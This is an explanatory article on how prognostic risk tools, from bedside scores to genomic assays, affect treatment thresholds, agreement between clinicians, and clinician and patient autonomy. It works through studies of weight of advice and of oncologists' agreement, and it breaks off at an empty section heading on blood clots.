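# How prognostic tools affect the consistency of clinical decisions and the autonomy of clinicians and patients

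## Prognostic tools, variation in care and the two kinds of autonomy

A prognostic tool estimates a patient's predicted risk, which is the chance that the patient will have a particular outcome over a stated period, such as death within six months or the return of a cancer within five years. Doctors have always made such forecasts in their heads, and mostly they still do. With a tool, anyone who enters the same facts gets the same figure, so two doctors who would have guessed differently can start from one estimate. They may still choose different treatments. They may also agree on a treatment that is wrong for the patient, or agree only because neither felt free to depart from the tool's estimate. Consistency, quality and freedom of judgement do not always change together, so evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

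### Kinds of tool

Prognostic tools range from scores that a doctor can work out on paper to software that runs automatically. Bedside scores are among the simplest. The clinician gives points for a few facts about the patient, adds them up and reads off a risk. Kidney specialists have several for people on dialysis, including the Couchoud score, which takes the patient's mobility into account. Researchers in Vermont tested it against two other tools in *Nephrology providers' perspective and use of mortality prognostic tools in dialysis patients*.

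*Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials* (Vickers, Kattan and Sargent, 2007) describes an online calculator for colorectal cancer, based on data from 3,302 patients in seven randomised trials of chemotherapy after surgery. The doctor enters the patient's age, the stage of the cancer, the state of the lymph nodes and a few other details. The calculator returns the patient's chance of being alive and free of disease at five years, with and without chemotherapy.

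For a genomic assay, a laboratory measures the activity of selected genes in a sample of the tumour and converts the result into a score. The 21-gene assay, for example, scores the risk that an early breast cancer will come back.

Other prognostic tools are machine-learning models that run inside the electronic health record. The health system of the University of California, Davis, built the model described in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* from its own records and insurance claims. The model estimates each patient's risk of a hospital admission or an emergency visit over the next 12 months, and staff use it to find people who might benefit from extra help with their care. The survey behind *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* covered eight uses of such models. They include predicting how an inpatient's condition will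 change and identifying high-risk outpatients, but also recommending treatments, which goes beyond prognosis.

### Why a high risk need not mean a large benefit

Prognosis concerns what will happen to a patient. A treatment decision turns on something else, namely how much the treatment would change what happens. To estimate that, a tool needs two predicted risks for the same person, one with the treatment and one without, and the difference between them is the predicted benefit. Vickers and colleagues give invented figures for a treatment that prevents some bad event, such as a death or a recurrence. Three of their patients, with the percentages rounded, look like this:

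| Patient | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 31% | 2 points |
| B | 35% | 22% | 13 points |
| C | 48% | 41% | 7 points |

B has the most to gain from treatment, even though C has the worst prognosis. B also gains over six times as much as A, although their prognoses are nearly the same. A doctor who saw only the column of untreated risks would give C the highest priority and see no reason to treat A and B differently.

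This happens because the features that make a disease dangerous are not always the ones that make it respond to treatment. In breast cancer, as Vickers and colleagues point out, a large tumour that has spread to the lymph nodes raises the risk of death, while the response to chemotherapy depends on whether the tumour carries oestrogen receptors. The builders of some tools estimate the untreated risk from a group of past patients and then apply one relative reduction, taken from a trial, to everybody. If a treatment cuts everyone's risk by a quarter, a patient at 40% risk gains ten percentage points and a patient at 8% gains two. In these tools, higher risk means larger benefit only because the builders assumed a constant relative effect.

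Even a sound estimate of benefit does not settle whether to treat, because people differ in their treatment threshold, the point at which they judge a treatment worth its harms. An accurate tool can also be useless when the right decision is already clear. Nobody would consult a model before giving antibiotics for bacterial meningitis, because they work very well, carry little risk and prevent death.

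### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are the two standard ways to check predicted risks against outcomes. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk will have the outcome. Discrimination is how well the tool ranks patients who will have the outcome above those who will not. The usual measure of discrimination is the C statistic, the chance that the tool gave a higher risk to a patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. For yes-or-no outcomes, it equals the area under the curve (AUC). Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Among the Vermont dialysis patients, the Couchoud score had a C statistic of 0.77 for death within six months, and the other two tools each scored 0.68.

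A tool can rank patients well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated tool would leave the ranking, and so the C statistic, unchanged, but every patient would hear a figure half what it should be. Conversely, 14% of the Vermont patients died within six months, so a tool that gave each of them a risk of 14% would be perfectly calibrated for the group but could not tell any two of them apart. Ranking may be enough for deciding whom to see first, but deciding whether a risk is high enough to justify an operation requires an accurate figure.

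Doctors' own forecasts can be checked in the same way. In *Acute internal medicine physicians' clinical intuition based on acute care telephone referral*, doctors estimated the chance that a newly referred patient would die within 31 days. Their AUC was 0.73, which means they ranked patients by risk reasonably well, but on average they set the risk too high. With cancer patients in palliative care, clinicians tend to make the opposite error. *Creation of clinical algorithms for decision-making in oncology* cites repeated findings that they are too optimistic about survival. Accuracy also varies between clinicians. The Vermont researchers asked kidney specialists the "surprise question", whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within a stated time. The answers were right 68% of the time on average, but individual scores ranged from 47% to 91%. If doctors' forecasts are that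 uneven, a shared estimate could make them more consistent.

A prognostic tool helps only if somebody keeps its estimates accurate. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that, among US hospitals with machine learning in their record systems in 2024, 70.7% reported checking accuracy for all or most of their models and 56.9% reported checking for bias. That was an improvement on 2023. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) warns that statistical rules become less accurate as the population they are applied to diverges from the one they were built on, and that medical risk scores can go unrevised for decades.

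### How differently doctors treat similar patients

The argument for giving clinicians a common estimate starts from how much their care varies. *Physician Practice Pattern Variations in Common Clinical Scenarios* (Song, Kannan and colleagues, 2022) measured this variation within five US metropolitan areas, so regional differences could not explain it. The study used insurance claims from 2016 to 2019 and covered 8,788 physicians in seven specialties, about two-thirds of all such specialists in those areas. It examined 14 common situations in which guidelines or trials indicate which care is better on average. In each situation, it assigned every patient to the doctor most plausibly responsible, either the surgeon who operated or the specialist the patient had seen most over three years. It then ranked doctors with at least ten patients in that situation by how appropriate their care was,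 and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. The ranges below run across the five areas.

| Situation | Better care, on average | Most appropriate fifth | Least appropriate fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyhole joint surgery for new hip or knee osteoarthritis | Not operating | 2.1–3.4% | 25.5–30.7% |
| Spinal fusion for low back pain | Not operating | 5.6–22.5% | 57.3–79.2% |
| Caesarean delivery in low-risk pregnancy | Fewer caesareans | 5.0–17.3% | 51.0–61.5% |
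| Statins for chronic coronary artery disease | Prescribing | 54.3–70.9% | 30.5–42.6% |

Luck alone would produce some gap between the doctors at the top and bottom of such a ranking. The team allowed for this by pulling uncertain results towards the local average, and luck is unlikely to explain a 50-point gap in spinal fusion. Adjusting for patients' age, sex, diagnoses and neighbourhood barely changed the results. In the one area where the researchers knew which organisation each doctor belonged to, doctors within the same organisation differed more than the organisations' averages did.

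A weakness of claims data is that they do not record how bad the pain was or what the patient wanted. A surgeon to whom colleagues refer their most desperate cases will therefore seem unusually keen to operate. Song and colleagues accept that their figures may overstate the influence of doctors' own decisions, and they urge caution in comparing individual physicians. Predicting each patient's risk would also not remove all the differences between physicians. When a surgeon keeps performing an operation that trials have found does not help, such as keyhole surgery for osteoarthritis, the reason is not a missing prognosis.

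Clinicians mostly attribute variation in care to differences among themselves. *Practice variation and practice guidelines* (Cook, Pencille and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 250 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the Mayo Clinic and two of its community sites. Of the 153 who reached the questions on causes, 89% said that differences in clinicians' style and preferences had a moderate or high impact on variation, and 88% said the same of experience and training. Patients' preferences came lower, at 65%, and lack of access to guidelines lowest, at 57%. These are opinions from one institution, with a response rate of 41%, but they fit the claims data, since colleagues in one organisation presumably have access to the same guidelines. Although 88% of the clinicians wanted variation substantially reduced, 64% agreed that most of it reflects relevant differences between clinical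 situations.

### Which differences need correcting

Both views can be right, because only some variation is a failing. John Wennberg, whose atlases of regional care made the subject famous, called differences in care "unwarranted" when neither the patient's illness nor the patient's preferences explain them. *What is quality in long covid care?* recounts his definition and adds that variation can also be warranted. Two patients with the same cancer and the same predicted risk may rightly get different treatments if one is more afraid of recurrence than of chemotherapy and the other is not. But if two doctors would treat the same patient differently, the difference needs some other justification, because her illness and preferences are the same in both cases.

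*Practice variation in induction of labor* adds the condition that variation is unwarranted only where compelling evidence supports a recommendation. This narrows the category considerably, because much of medicine lacks such evidence. *Standardized clinical assessment and management plans revisited* cites an analysis of paediatric cardiologists' decisions in which fewer than 20% were based on published research and the analysts judged almost 15% arbitrary.

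The two kinds of variation in practice are hard to tell apart because the routine data behind most studies do not record preferences, a limit that *Regional variation in access to and quality of acute stroke care* acknowledges for its German figures. *Pediatric Emergency Care Variation* goes further, arguing that large datasets miss the reasons for emergency physicians' decisions and so may make expertise look like idiosyncrasy. The warning is fair, but a doctor's reasons are not always good ones. When reviewers examined departures from the standard plans used in paediatric cardiology, they judged about half unjustified, most often because of arbitrary physician preference, patient or family preferences that they did not accept, or poor records. Preventing every departure would therefore have removed about as many justified decisions as unjustified ones.

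### Clinician autonomy and patient autonomy

Clinician autonomy is a clinician's real freedom to judge a case and act on that judgement within professional standards. Patient autonomy is a patient's ability to make an informed choice that reflects their own values. In many consultations the two coincide, because a doctor who is free to judge the case is also free to listen to the patient. They can also conflict, because a surgeon can use that freedom to talk a reluctant patient into a fusion instead of respecting the patient's reluctance. People often overlook this difference when they speak of protecting "autonomy" from algorithms.

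Clinician and patient autonomy conflict most plainly over who decides how much benefit is enough. Patients disagree about how unpleasant chemotherapy is and how much risk reduction would make it worthwhile. A doctor who applies a personal threshold to everyone exercises clinician autonomy but limits that of patients, and a guideline with one fixed threshold can override both doctor and patient. The two can also conflict when patients request treatment that the doctor thinks is unjustified. In the Mayo survey, 81% agreed that clinicians should resist patients' requests that lack solid evidence of benefit. Such a refusal need not violate patient autonomy, which is a claim to an informed choice among reasonable options, not to any treatment on demand. In the consulting room, however, the doctor usually decides which options are reasonable.

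A prognostic tool can shift the balance between clinicians' and patients' autonomy in either direction. Cook and colleagues note that doctors have long resisted guidelines, partly because they fear losing autonomy. But *Facilitators and Barriers of the Use of Prognostic Models* brings together studies of acute neurological care in which clinicians said that models reassured them about their own judgement and gave less experienced colleagues some grounding. A patient who sees the estimate may be better able to question the doctor's advice, or may take the number as final.

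### The older dispute over formulas and judgement

Psychologists were arguing over whether clinicians should defer to formulas long before hospitals had computers. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about 20 studies that compared experts' judgement with a statistical rule. In every study the rule did at least as well. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covered 136 studies, of which 64 clearly favoured the formula, 64 found the two about equal and 8 favoured the clinicians, who in most studies had more information than the formula. A clear difference meant, for example, 60% correct against 50%. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000),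 put the average advantage of formulas at about 10%. Recht reports that a 2006 meta-analysis had similar results, with 52% of its 48 comparisons favouring the statistical method and 10% favouring the clinicians.

Recht thinks the result is almost inevitable when the possible outcomes are few, the clinician and the rule use the same recorded facts, and both are scored on their average success. Under those conditions, the best possible forecast for a group of identical-looking cases depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group, which is the frequency that a rule based on counting past cases estimates. Meehl knew that a clinician may notice something missing from the recorded facts. His example was a professor who goes to the cinema on nine Fridays out of ten but has just broken his leg. He replied that the accuracy of such insights must also be shown over many cases.

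The findings have limited bearing on treatment choice because they concern the accuracy of forecasts, and an accurate forecast of risk can point to the wrong person to treat, as patients A, B and C above show. Some of the 136 studies did deal with treatment recommendations, but the totals pool them with studies of parole violations and success in training. The studies also compare the clinician with the formula, whereas in a hospital the clinician sees the formula's output and then decides. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* raises both objections in the related field of diagnosis. Accuracy scores also do not settle how to weigh a recurrence against months of side effects. A doctor and a formula with identical accuracy will still lead to different treatments if the doctor, the patient and the people who built the formula weigh those harms differently.

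## How a predicted risk becomes a treatment decision

Two doctors given the same patient and the same predicted risk can still make opposite decisions. They may have started with different estimates of the risk, or trust the tool to different degrees. They may also agree on the risk but disagree about how high it must be before treatment is worth its harms. Few doctors put numbers on these judgments, but considering them separately shows which ones a prognostic tool can change.

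### From estimate to threshold

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30% chance of a stroke and then sees a tool's prediction of 10%. She will probably settle on an estimate between the two. Her weight of advice, w, measures how far she moves toward the tool's prediction, from 0 if she keeps her own estimate to 1 if she adopts the tool's.

revised estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × predicted risk

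If w is 0.25, she moves a quarter of the way toward the advice and ends at 25%. To measure w, experimenters ask for an estimate, show the advice, and ask for a second estimate. They then divide the change in the estimate by the gap between the first estimate and the advice.

Whether 25% is high enough to treat depends on her treatment threshold. A treatment with a relative risk reduction of RRR lowers the patient's risk by risk × RRR. Multiplying that by B, the harm of the event, gives the expected gain. Against it stands H, the harm of the treatment, which covers side effects, cost and the nuisance of taking it. Treatment is worthwhile if the gain is larger than H, or, rearranged:

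treat when risk > H / (B × RRR)

Only the ratio of H to B matters, so doctors don't need a unit for measuring harm. *Estimating treatment effects for individual patients* (Dorresteijn, Visseren and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a trial of rosuvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in healthy people. If a doctor regards a cardiovascular event as 20 times as bad as ten years of daily tablets, the drug is worth prescribing only if it lowers the ten-year risk by more than 1/20, or five percentage points. In the trial it cut the risk by 44%, so her threshold for treatment is a ten-year risk of 5% divided by 0.44, or about 11%.

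The same ratio can be expressed as the number of people a doctor would be willing to treat for ten years to prevent one event. A doctor who would treat at most 50 has a predicted-risk threshold of about 4.5%, and one who would treat at most 15 has a threshold of about 15%. By one common risk score, the middle half of the trial's participants stood to gain between 2.6 and 7.0 percentage points from treatment. The first doctor would therefore treat more than three-quarters of the participants and the second only a little over a quarter, even though both accept the same predictions. Dorresteijn and colleagues call the right threshold subjective and do not choose one.

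The formula assumes a constant relative effect, as do the tools that apply one relative reduction to everybody. That assumption seems to have been close enough in the rosuvastatin trial, since a model that let the effect vary did about as well as the models that held it constant.

According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, Pauker and Kassirer introduced the idea of a threshold in 1975 for doctors who must decide on treatment without knowing whether the patient has the disease. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives a formula for the threshold equivalent to H / (H + B), where H is the harm to people treated without having the disease and B is the net benefit to those who have it. A preventive drug needs a different formula because everyone who takes it bears the harm, including the people whose heart attacks it prevents.

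Doctors rarely calculate either version. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they usually weigh harm and benefit by intuition. They may treat for malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

### How far clinicians move towards a tool

*An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022) measured the weight of advice for a prognosis. The 283 participants worked in palliative care, nearly all in the UK. They were 138 doctors, 116 nurses and 29 others, such as physiotherapists. Each read summaries of five real patients with advanced cancer and estimated each patient's chance of living another two weeks. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own.

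That second estimate always came from PiPS-B14, a prognostic tool for advanced cancer, but the researchers told only half the participants this. Of the other half, they told doctors that it came from a nurse and everyone else that it came from a doctor.

Palliative clinicians who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 44% of the way towards it on average, against 31% for those who thought it came from a colleague. Doctors moved somewhat less towards the algorithm than nurses did (40% against 46%), and total years of experience made almost no difference. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets, mostly from outside medicine. They found that people moved 32% of the way towards advisers described in ways that suggested poor advice, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice.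 The palliative clinicians therefore gave the algorithm about as much weight as people give an adviser described as good, and gave a colleague about as much as one described as poor.

The source of the advice may not fully explain the gap. The researchers told only the algorithm group that the tool had proved as accurate as a doctor's or a nurse's prediction. That reassurance might account for the gap by itself, since the meta-analysis found a difference about as large between neutral and favourable descriptions. There is some evidence against this explanation. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) gave a random half of their GPs a description of an algorithm's origin and accuracy, and found no clear effect on how much the GPs changed their judgements. Bruun's experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because it changed the source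 and the reassurance together.

A higher weight also doesn't mean that the clinicians trusted the algorithm too much. When two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, it is best to average them, which gives each a weight of 0.5. PiPS-B14 has done about as well as an agreed estimate from several professionals, so a weight of 0.44 was, if anything, slightly low. The clinicians who were told that the advice came from a colleague gave it less weight, although it was the same advice.

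Participants in the experiment estimated survival but did not choose a treatment, and Bruun and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how large a difference in the weight given to advice would have to be to affect care. Participants also did not see the patient or know how fast the patient was declining. The paper is inconsistent about whether advice of 50%, 75% or 90% meant the chance of death or of survival. It probably meant survival, because the average estimate of survival rose from 65% to 69% after the advice.

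### Why an average weight can mislead

In a study by Pálfi and colleagues, 157 GPs each read 20 written cases of possible bowel cancer. An algorithm estimated the chance that the patient already had the disease. This is diagnosis rather than prognosis, but the GPs faced the same task of combining the algorithm's estimate with their own. They gave the algorithm's estimate an average weight of 0.54, although only 12% of responses had a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. In 29% of responses the GPs kept their first estimate, and in 27% they adopted the algorithm's. GPs who were surer of their first estimate changed it less.

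*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) explains how an average can hide a mixture of ignoring and adopting advice. A person who ignores advice 70% of the time and adopts it 30% of the time gives it an average weight of 0.3 without ever compromising between the advice and their own judgment. The study's participants, who judged the proportions of blue and orange in a display with a machine's help, mostly did compromise. Whether people average or choose seems to vary with the task, so we can't assume that clinicians average.

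The mix of weights clinicians give a tool can affect their consistency more than the average weight does. If everyone gives the tool the same weight, w, the gap between any two clinicians' estimates shrinks to (1 − w) times its original size, because the tool adds the same amount to both. At a weight of 0.44, two doctors who start ten points apart end 5.6 points apart, whatever the predicted risk.

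Unequal weights can reverse this. Take two doctors who estimate 30% and 34% and then see a prediction of 10%. If the first adopts it and the second ignores it, a gap of four points becomes a gap of 24. For a larger group, provided the weights are unrelated to the estimates, the result is:

new variance = [(1 − m)² + s²] × old variance + s² × d²

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Here m is the average weight, s is the standard deviation of the weights, and d is the distance between the clinicians' average estimate and the predicted risk. The term s² × d² is variance that did not exist before the clinicians saw the tool, and doubling d quadruples it.

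Suppose a group's estimates average 30%, with a standard deviation of eight points, and the tool predicts a risk of 10%. If everyone gave the tool a weight of 0.54, the standard deviation would fall to 3.7 points. If the weights varied as much as the GPs' did (a standard deviation of 0.41 around the same average), the standard deviation of the estimates would rise to 9.6 points. With weights this uneven, using the tool spreads the estimates further apart whenever its figure is more than about two standard deviations from the group's average. The calculation is rough, because the 0.41 reflects differences between cases as well as between doctors. But it suggests that surprising predictions, which are the most informative, are also the most likely to increase disagreement in a group whose members trust the tool to different degrees.

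### How agreement can rise or fall

Clinicians may make different decisions even when risk estimates converge. For example, four clinicians might assess the same patient and share a treatment threshold of 15%, while the tool predicts a risk of 10%.

| Own estimate | Decision alone | After moving 44% of the way | After adopting the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Do not treat | 8.9%, do not treat | 10%, do not treat |
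| 12% | Do not treat | 11.1%, do not treat | 10%, do not treat |
| 20% | Treat | 15.6%, treat | 10%, do not treat |
| 25% | Treat | 18.4%, treat | 10%, do not treat |

Without the prediction, two of the four clinicians would treat the patient and two would not. If all four trusted the prediction fully, none would treat her. If they gave it the average weight that the palliative clinicians gave the algorithm, the range of their estimates would narrow from 17 percentage points to 9.5, but no decision would change. The clinician who began at 25% would drop below the treatment threshold only if the weight exceeded two-thirds. A study that measured only estimates would find a marked gain in consistency, even though the patient's treatment would still depend on which clinician she saw.

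In a second group of three clinicians, the thresholds differ as well as the estimates. The predicted risk is 16%.

| Own estimate | Treatment threshold | Decision alone | After adopting the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | Treat | Treat |
| 25% | 20% | Treat | Do not treat |
| 40% | 15% | Treat | Treat |

This time, the three stop agreeing once they fully trust the prediction. They had disagreed all along about how much risk justifies treatment, but their own risk estimates were so high that all three would have treated. If the true risk is 16%, they agreed earlier only because they all overestimated it, so the new disagreement may well be an improvement.

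Once everyone adopts the same prediction, they will disagree only if it falls between their lowest and highest thresholds. The first group shared a single threshold, so they could not disagree. In the second group, the prediction of 16% fell between thresholds of 10% and 20%. A prognostic tool can align clinicians' estimates but not their values, so agreement may rise or fall. Neither result shows whether the decisions were good. If the first patient's true risk was 22%, the tool produced perfect agreement by turning two sound decisions into errors.

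Some tools also estimate the harm of treatment. VTE-PREDICT, for example, estimates the risk of bleeding in people who have had a clot in a vein. But somebody must still decide how many bleeds are worth risking to prevent one clot.

### Whether thresholds yield to a number

A doctor might change her threshold after seeing a prediction. The nearest evidence again concerns suspected cancer, where the doctor decides whether to refer the patient urgently to a specialist. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) also asked the 157 GPs how likely they were to refer each patient, before and after seeing the algorithm's estimate. On average, the GPs' risk estimates moved about ten percentage points towards the algorithm's. Their inclination to refer changed in 26% of responses, but they switched between referring and not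 referring in only 3%.

A low referral threshold would explain part of this. The researchers judged the decisions against a threshold of 3% from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. In 70% of responses, the GP's first estimate was higher than the algorithm's. When GPs became less inclined to refer, their estimates had fallen from 23% to 8% on average, which is still well above 3%. However, few of the GPs seem to have known the official threshold, so their own may have been different. GPs were also more willing to change their inclination when the algorithm showed that they had underestimated the risk than when they had overestimated it. Several explained that they preferred to err on the side of caution.

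Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025) studied those values directly in *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*. They showed 200 other GPs nine similar cases, then asked them how they saw the benefits and harms of referral. GPs who saw more benefit in referral, for patients or for the health service, were more likely to refer, even after accounting for how high they judged the risk to be. Seeing the algorithm's estimate did not detectably weaken this link, although there was a slight trend in that direction.

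The GPs differed widely in how many patients without cancer they would accept referring to find one with it. The average was 43, but 17% said 90 or more. A GP who would accept 90 such referrals per cancer has a referral threshold of about 1% risk, while the threshold of a GP who would accept only 20 is more than four times as high. The GPs' stated numbers did not predict who referred, so they are probably a crude measure of the thresholds that doctors act on. Some GPs may also have fitted their answers to their earlier decisions, because the questions about values came after the cases. Even so, the results give no sign that a shared estimate makes doctors' values more alike.

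Treatment decisions can be just as hard to change. *The value of the “Surgical Risk Preoperative Assessment System” (SURPAS)* reports a pilot of a surgical risk calculator in which 1.5% of providers said that seeing the risks had affected their decision about operating. Among patients, who have their own risk thresholds, 15.7% said the same.

Clinicians who agree on a patient's risk may still decide differently unless they are given a threshold for treatment. A directive tool supplies one by adding a recommended action to the predicted risk but, like a guideline with a single cut-off, it can override both doctor and patient. *Support of personalized medicine through risk-stratified treatment recommendations* describes a less rigid proposal by Quanstrum and Hayward, which has two thresholds. Above the upper one, doctors should recommend treatment whatever the patient's preferences, and below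 the lower one they should advise against it. Between the two, the benefit is small or uncertain enough for the patient's preferences to decide. If the thresholds were 10% and 20%, the patient with a 16% risk would fall between them, and the disagreement among her three clinicians would be a good reason to ask her what she wants.

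## Whether clinicians agree more when they see a prediction

In theory, a shared prediction can bring clinicians' decisions closer together or push them apart. Experiments in which clinicians judge the same cases with and without a prediction have produced mixed results. Agreement rose steeply among cancer specialists who saw the result of a genomic assay, but it did not rise, and may have fallen, among clinicians who saw a calculator's predictions for patients with blood clots.

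### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two clinicians make the same choice. But two clinicians who nearly always choose the same option will usually agree, whether or not they see the cases alike. If two oncologists each independently recommended chemotherapy to a random 10% of the same patients, on average they would both recommend it for 1% and both advise against it for 81%, so they would agree on 82%.

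Kappa removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two oncologists above score (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), which is 0. Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement below the level expected by chance scores below 0. By a common convention, 0.21 to 0.40 counts as fair agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial and anything higher as almost perfect. Correcting for chance matters here because a prognostic tool that leads clinicians to treat less often can raise raw agreement just by making "no" the usual answer.

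### Sixteen oncologists and the 21-gene assay

After surgery for a hormone-sensitive breast cancer, deciding whether to add chemotherapy is harder than deciding whether to give hormone-blocking drugs. The 21-gene assay, sold as Oncotype DX, gives a recurrence score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk that the cancer will return and a better chance that chemotherapy will help.

In *Oncotype DX results increase concordance in adjuvant chemotherapy recommendations*, Licata, Viale and colleagues (2023) sent 16 breast cancer specialists the records of 30 patients from a Milan hospital. Nine specialists worked in Italy and seven in the United States. The specialists first decided whether to recommend chemotherapy based on the patient's age, the size and grade of the tumour and similar facts. About two weeks later they decided again, this time with the recurrence score.

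Pairs of oncologists disagreed on an average of 27% of the patients before they saw the scores and 7% afterwards. To calculate kappa from the first figure, we need to know how often they would agree by chance. The oncologists recommended chemotherapy in 51% of their answers, so two of them answering at random at that rate would agree 0.51² + 0.49² = 50% of the time.

before: (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46

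With the scores, the rate of chemotherapy recommendations fell to 41%, which raises chance agreement slightly, to 52%.

after: (0.93 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.85

Licata and colleagues calculated kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, for every pair of oncologists. The average rose from 0.47 without the prediction to 0.85 with it, so little of the gain comes from the oncologists simply answering "no" more often.

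The oncologists changed 142 of their 480 recommendations, dropping chemotherapy in 94 and adding it in 48. In 11.5% of all recommendations, an oncologist went from being fairly or absolutely certain of one option to being fairly or absolutely certain of the opposite one.

| Group | Kappa without the score | Kappa with the score |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 oncologists | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| 6 juniors (within two years of finishing training) | 0.39 | 0.90 |
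| 10 seniors (at least 15 years' experience) | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 7 in the United States | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| 9 in Italy | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The groups whose members agreed least without the score agreed most once they saw it. Before seeing it, juniors had also recommended chemotherapy more often than seniors (62% of answers against 44%). Licata and colleagues think the Americans trusted the score more because they knew it better. American doctors have been able to order the assay since 2004, whereas Italy's national health service began paying for such tests only in 2021, the year after the experiment. Seniors may also have relied more on their own judgment, but the study did not measure how much weight anyone gave the score. The subgroup results are less reliable than their small p-values imply, because six juniors make only 15 pairs and each junior belongs to five of them, so one unusual doctor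 can shift a third of the comparisons.

One patient was 41 and premenopausal, with a 2.1 cm, intermediate-grade tumour that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Eight of the 16 oncologists on the panel recommended chemotherapy for her and eight did not, and none of them was absolutely certain. After they saw her recurrence score, which was 24, 14 recommended chemotherapy. Seven had changed their minds in favour of it and one had changed against it.

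The study had no control group that judged the cases twice without seeing a score. Doctors do not always give the same answer to the same case, so some of the 142 changes would probably have happened anyway. Judging the cases again seems less likely to make different doctors agree more with each other, so the rise in kappa is better evidence of the score's effect than the number of changed recommendations.

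The choice of cases is a bigger concern. All the patients had already had the assay, which doctors tend to order when they are unsure, and the researchers left out low-grade tumours. With easier cases, the oncologists would presumably have agreed more from the start, leaving less disagreement for the score to reduce.

### Two more panels of oncologists

Two other teams ran much the same experiment on more patients. In *The Level of Agreement Among Medical Oncologists on Adjuvant Chemotherapy Decision*, Alkushi, Omair and colleagues (2021) recruited 16 oncologists from Saudi Arabia and other Middle Eastern countries. The team waited a week between the two rounds and shuffled the cases to make it harder to repeat an answer from memory. In *How to Tackle Discordance in Adjuvant Chemotherapy Recommendations*, Boér, Kaposi and colleagues (2024) asked five Hungarian specialists about patients other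 doctors had treated.

| Study | Oncologists | Patients | Kappa without the score | Kappa with the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licata and colleagues | 16 | 30 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Boér and colleagues | 5 | 201 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Alkushi and colleagues | 16 | 145 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

Members of all three panels agreed with each other more when they saw the score, but agreement rose much less in the Middle Eastern panel. Working backwards from its kappa values, we estimate that two oncologists on that panel agreed on about 69% of patients without the score and 79% with it.

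Boér and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects how doctors interpreted the score at the time. Alkushi and colleagues used an older scheme in which 0 to 17 was low, 18 to 30 intermediate and 31 or more high. Two large trials, TAILORx in patients with clear lymph nodes and RxPONDER in patients with a few affected nodes, have since made the score easier to act on. They found that chemotherapy generally brings no benefit when the score is below 26, although some younger women may be an exception. Nearly 30% of the Middle Eastern patients had affected nodes, but the RxPONDER results appeared only after the panel had finished.

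The panel's answers fit this account. When the score was low, the share of answers in favour of chemotherapy fell from 35% to 12%. When it was high, the share rose from 63% to 94%. When it was intermediate, the share barely changed, from 56% to 53%. A share near one half does not prove that the oncologists disagreed about individual patients, since they could all have picked the same half. But there is no sign that an intermediate score settled much. (Boér and colleagues quote a figure of 33.6% for disagreement between experts in this group. In the original it is the share of answers in which an oncologist's second recommendation differed from the same oncologist's first.)

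In the Hungarian study, Boér and colleagues sorted their patients by what the guideline of the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network advises once the score is known. Hungary's own guideline is consistent with it, and the specialists used its categories in their recommendations.

| What the guideline advises, given the score | Patients on whom all five specialists agreed |
|---|---|
| Chemotherapy (score of 26 or more) | 98% |
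| No chemotherapy | 89% |
| Consider chemotherapy | 36% |

The "consider" category covers premenopausal women with clear lymph nodes and a score of 16 to 25, or with affected nodes and any score up to 25. Even with the score, the specialists split three to two over 32% of these patients, and kappa for the group rose only from 0.25 to 0.38. Across all 201 patients, at least one specialist still dissented over 48. Based on the published percentages, about 36 of those 48 were in the "consider" group, which held only slightly more than a quarter of all the patients.

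The percentages are a better guide here than separate kappas would be. Among the patients for whom the guideline advises chemotherapy, specialists cast only one vote against it. With votes this one-sided, chance agreement is already about 99%, so kappa would be roughly zero despite near-unanimity.

Boér and colleagues also compared the panel with the doctors who had treated the patients. Average kappa between a treating doctor and a panel member rose from 0.38 to 0.70, so the gain was not limited to specialists who knew they were in an experiment on paper. However, the treating doctors gave their "before" opinions in retrospect, from anonymised records. Their recommendations also did not always lead to treatment, as 15 of the 61 patients to whom they recommended chemotherapy refused it.

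### A randomised study of blood clots

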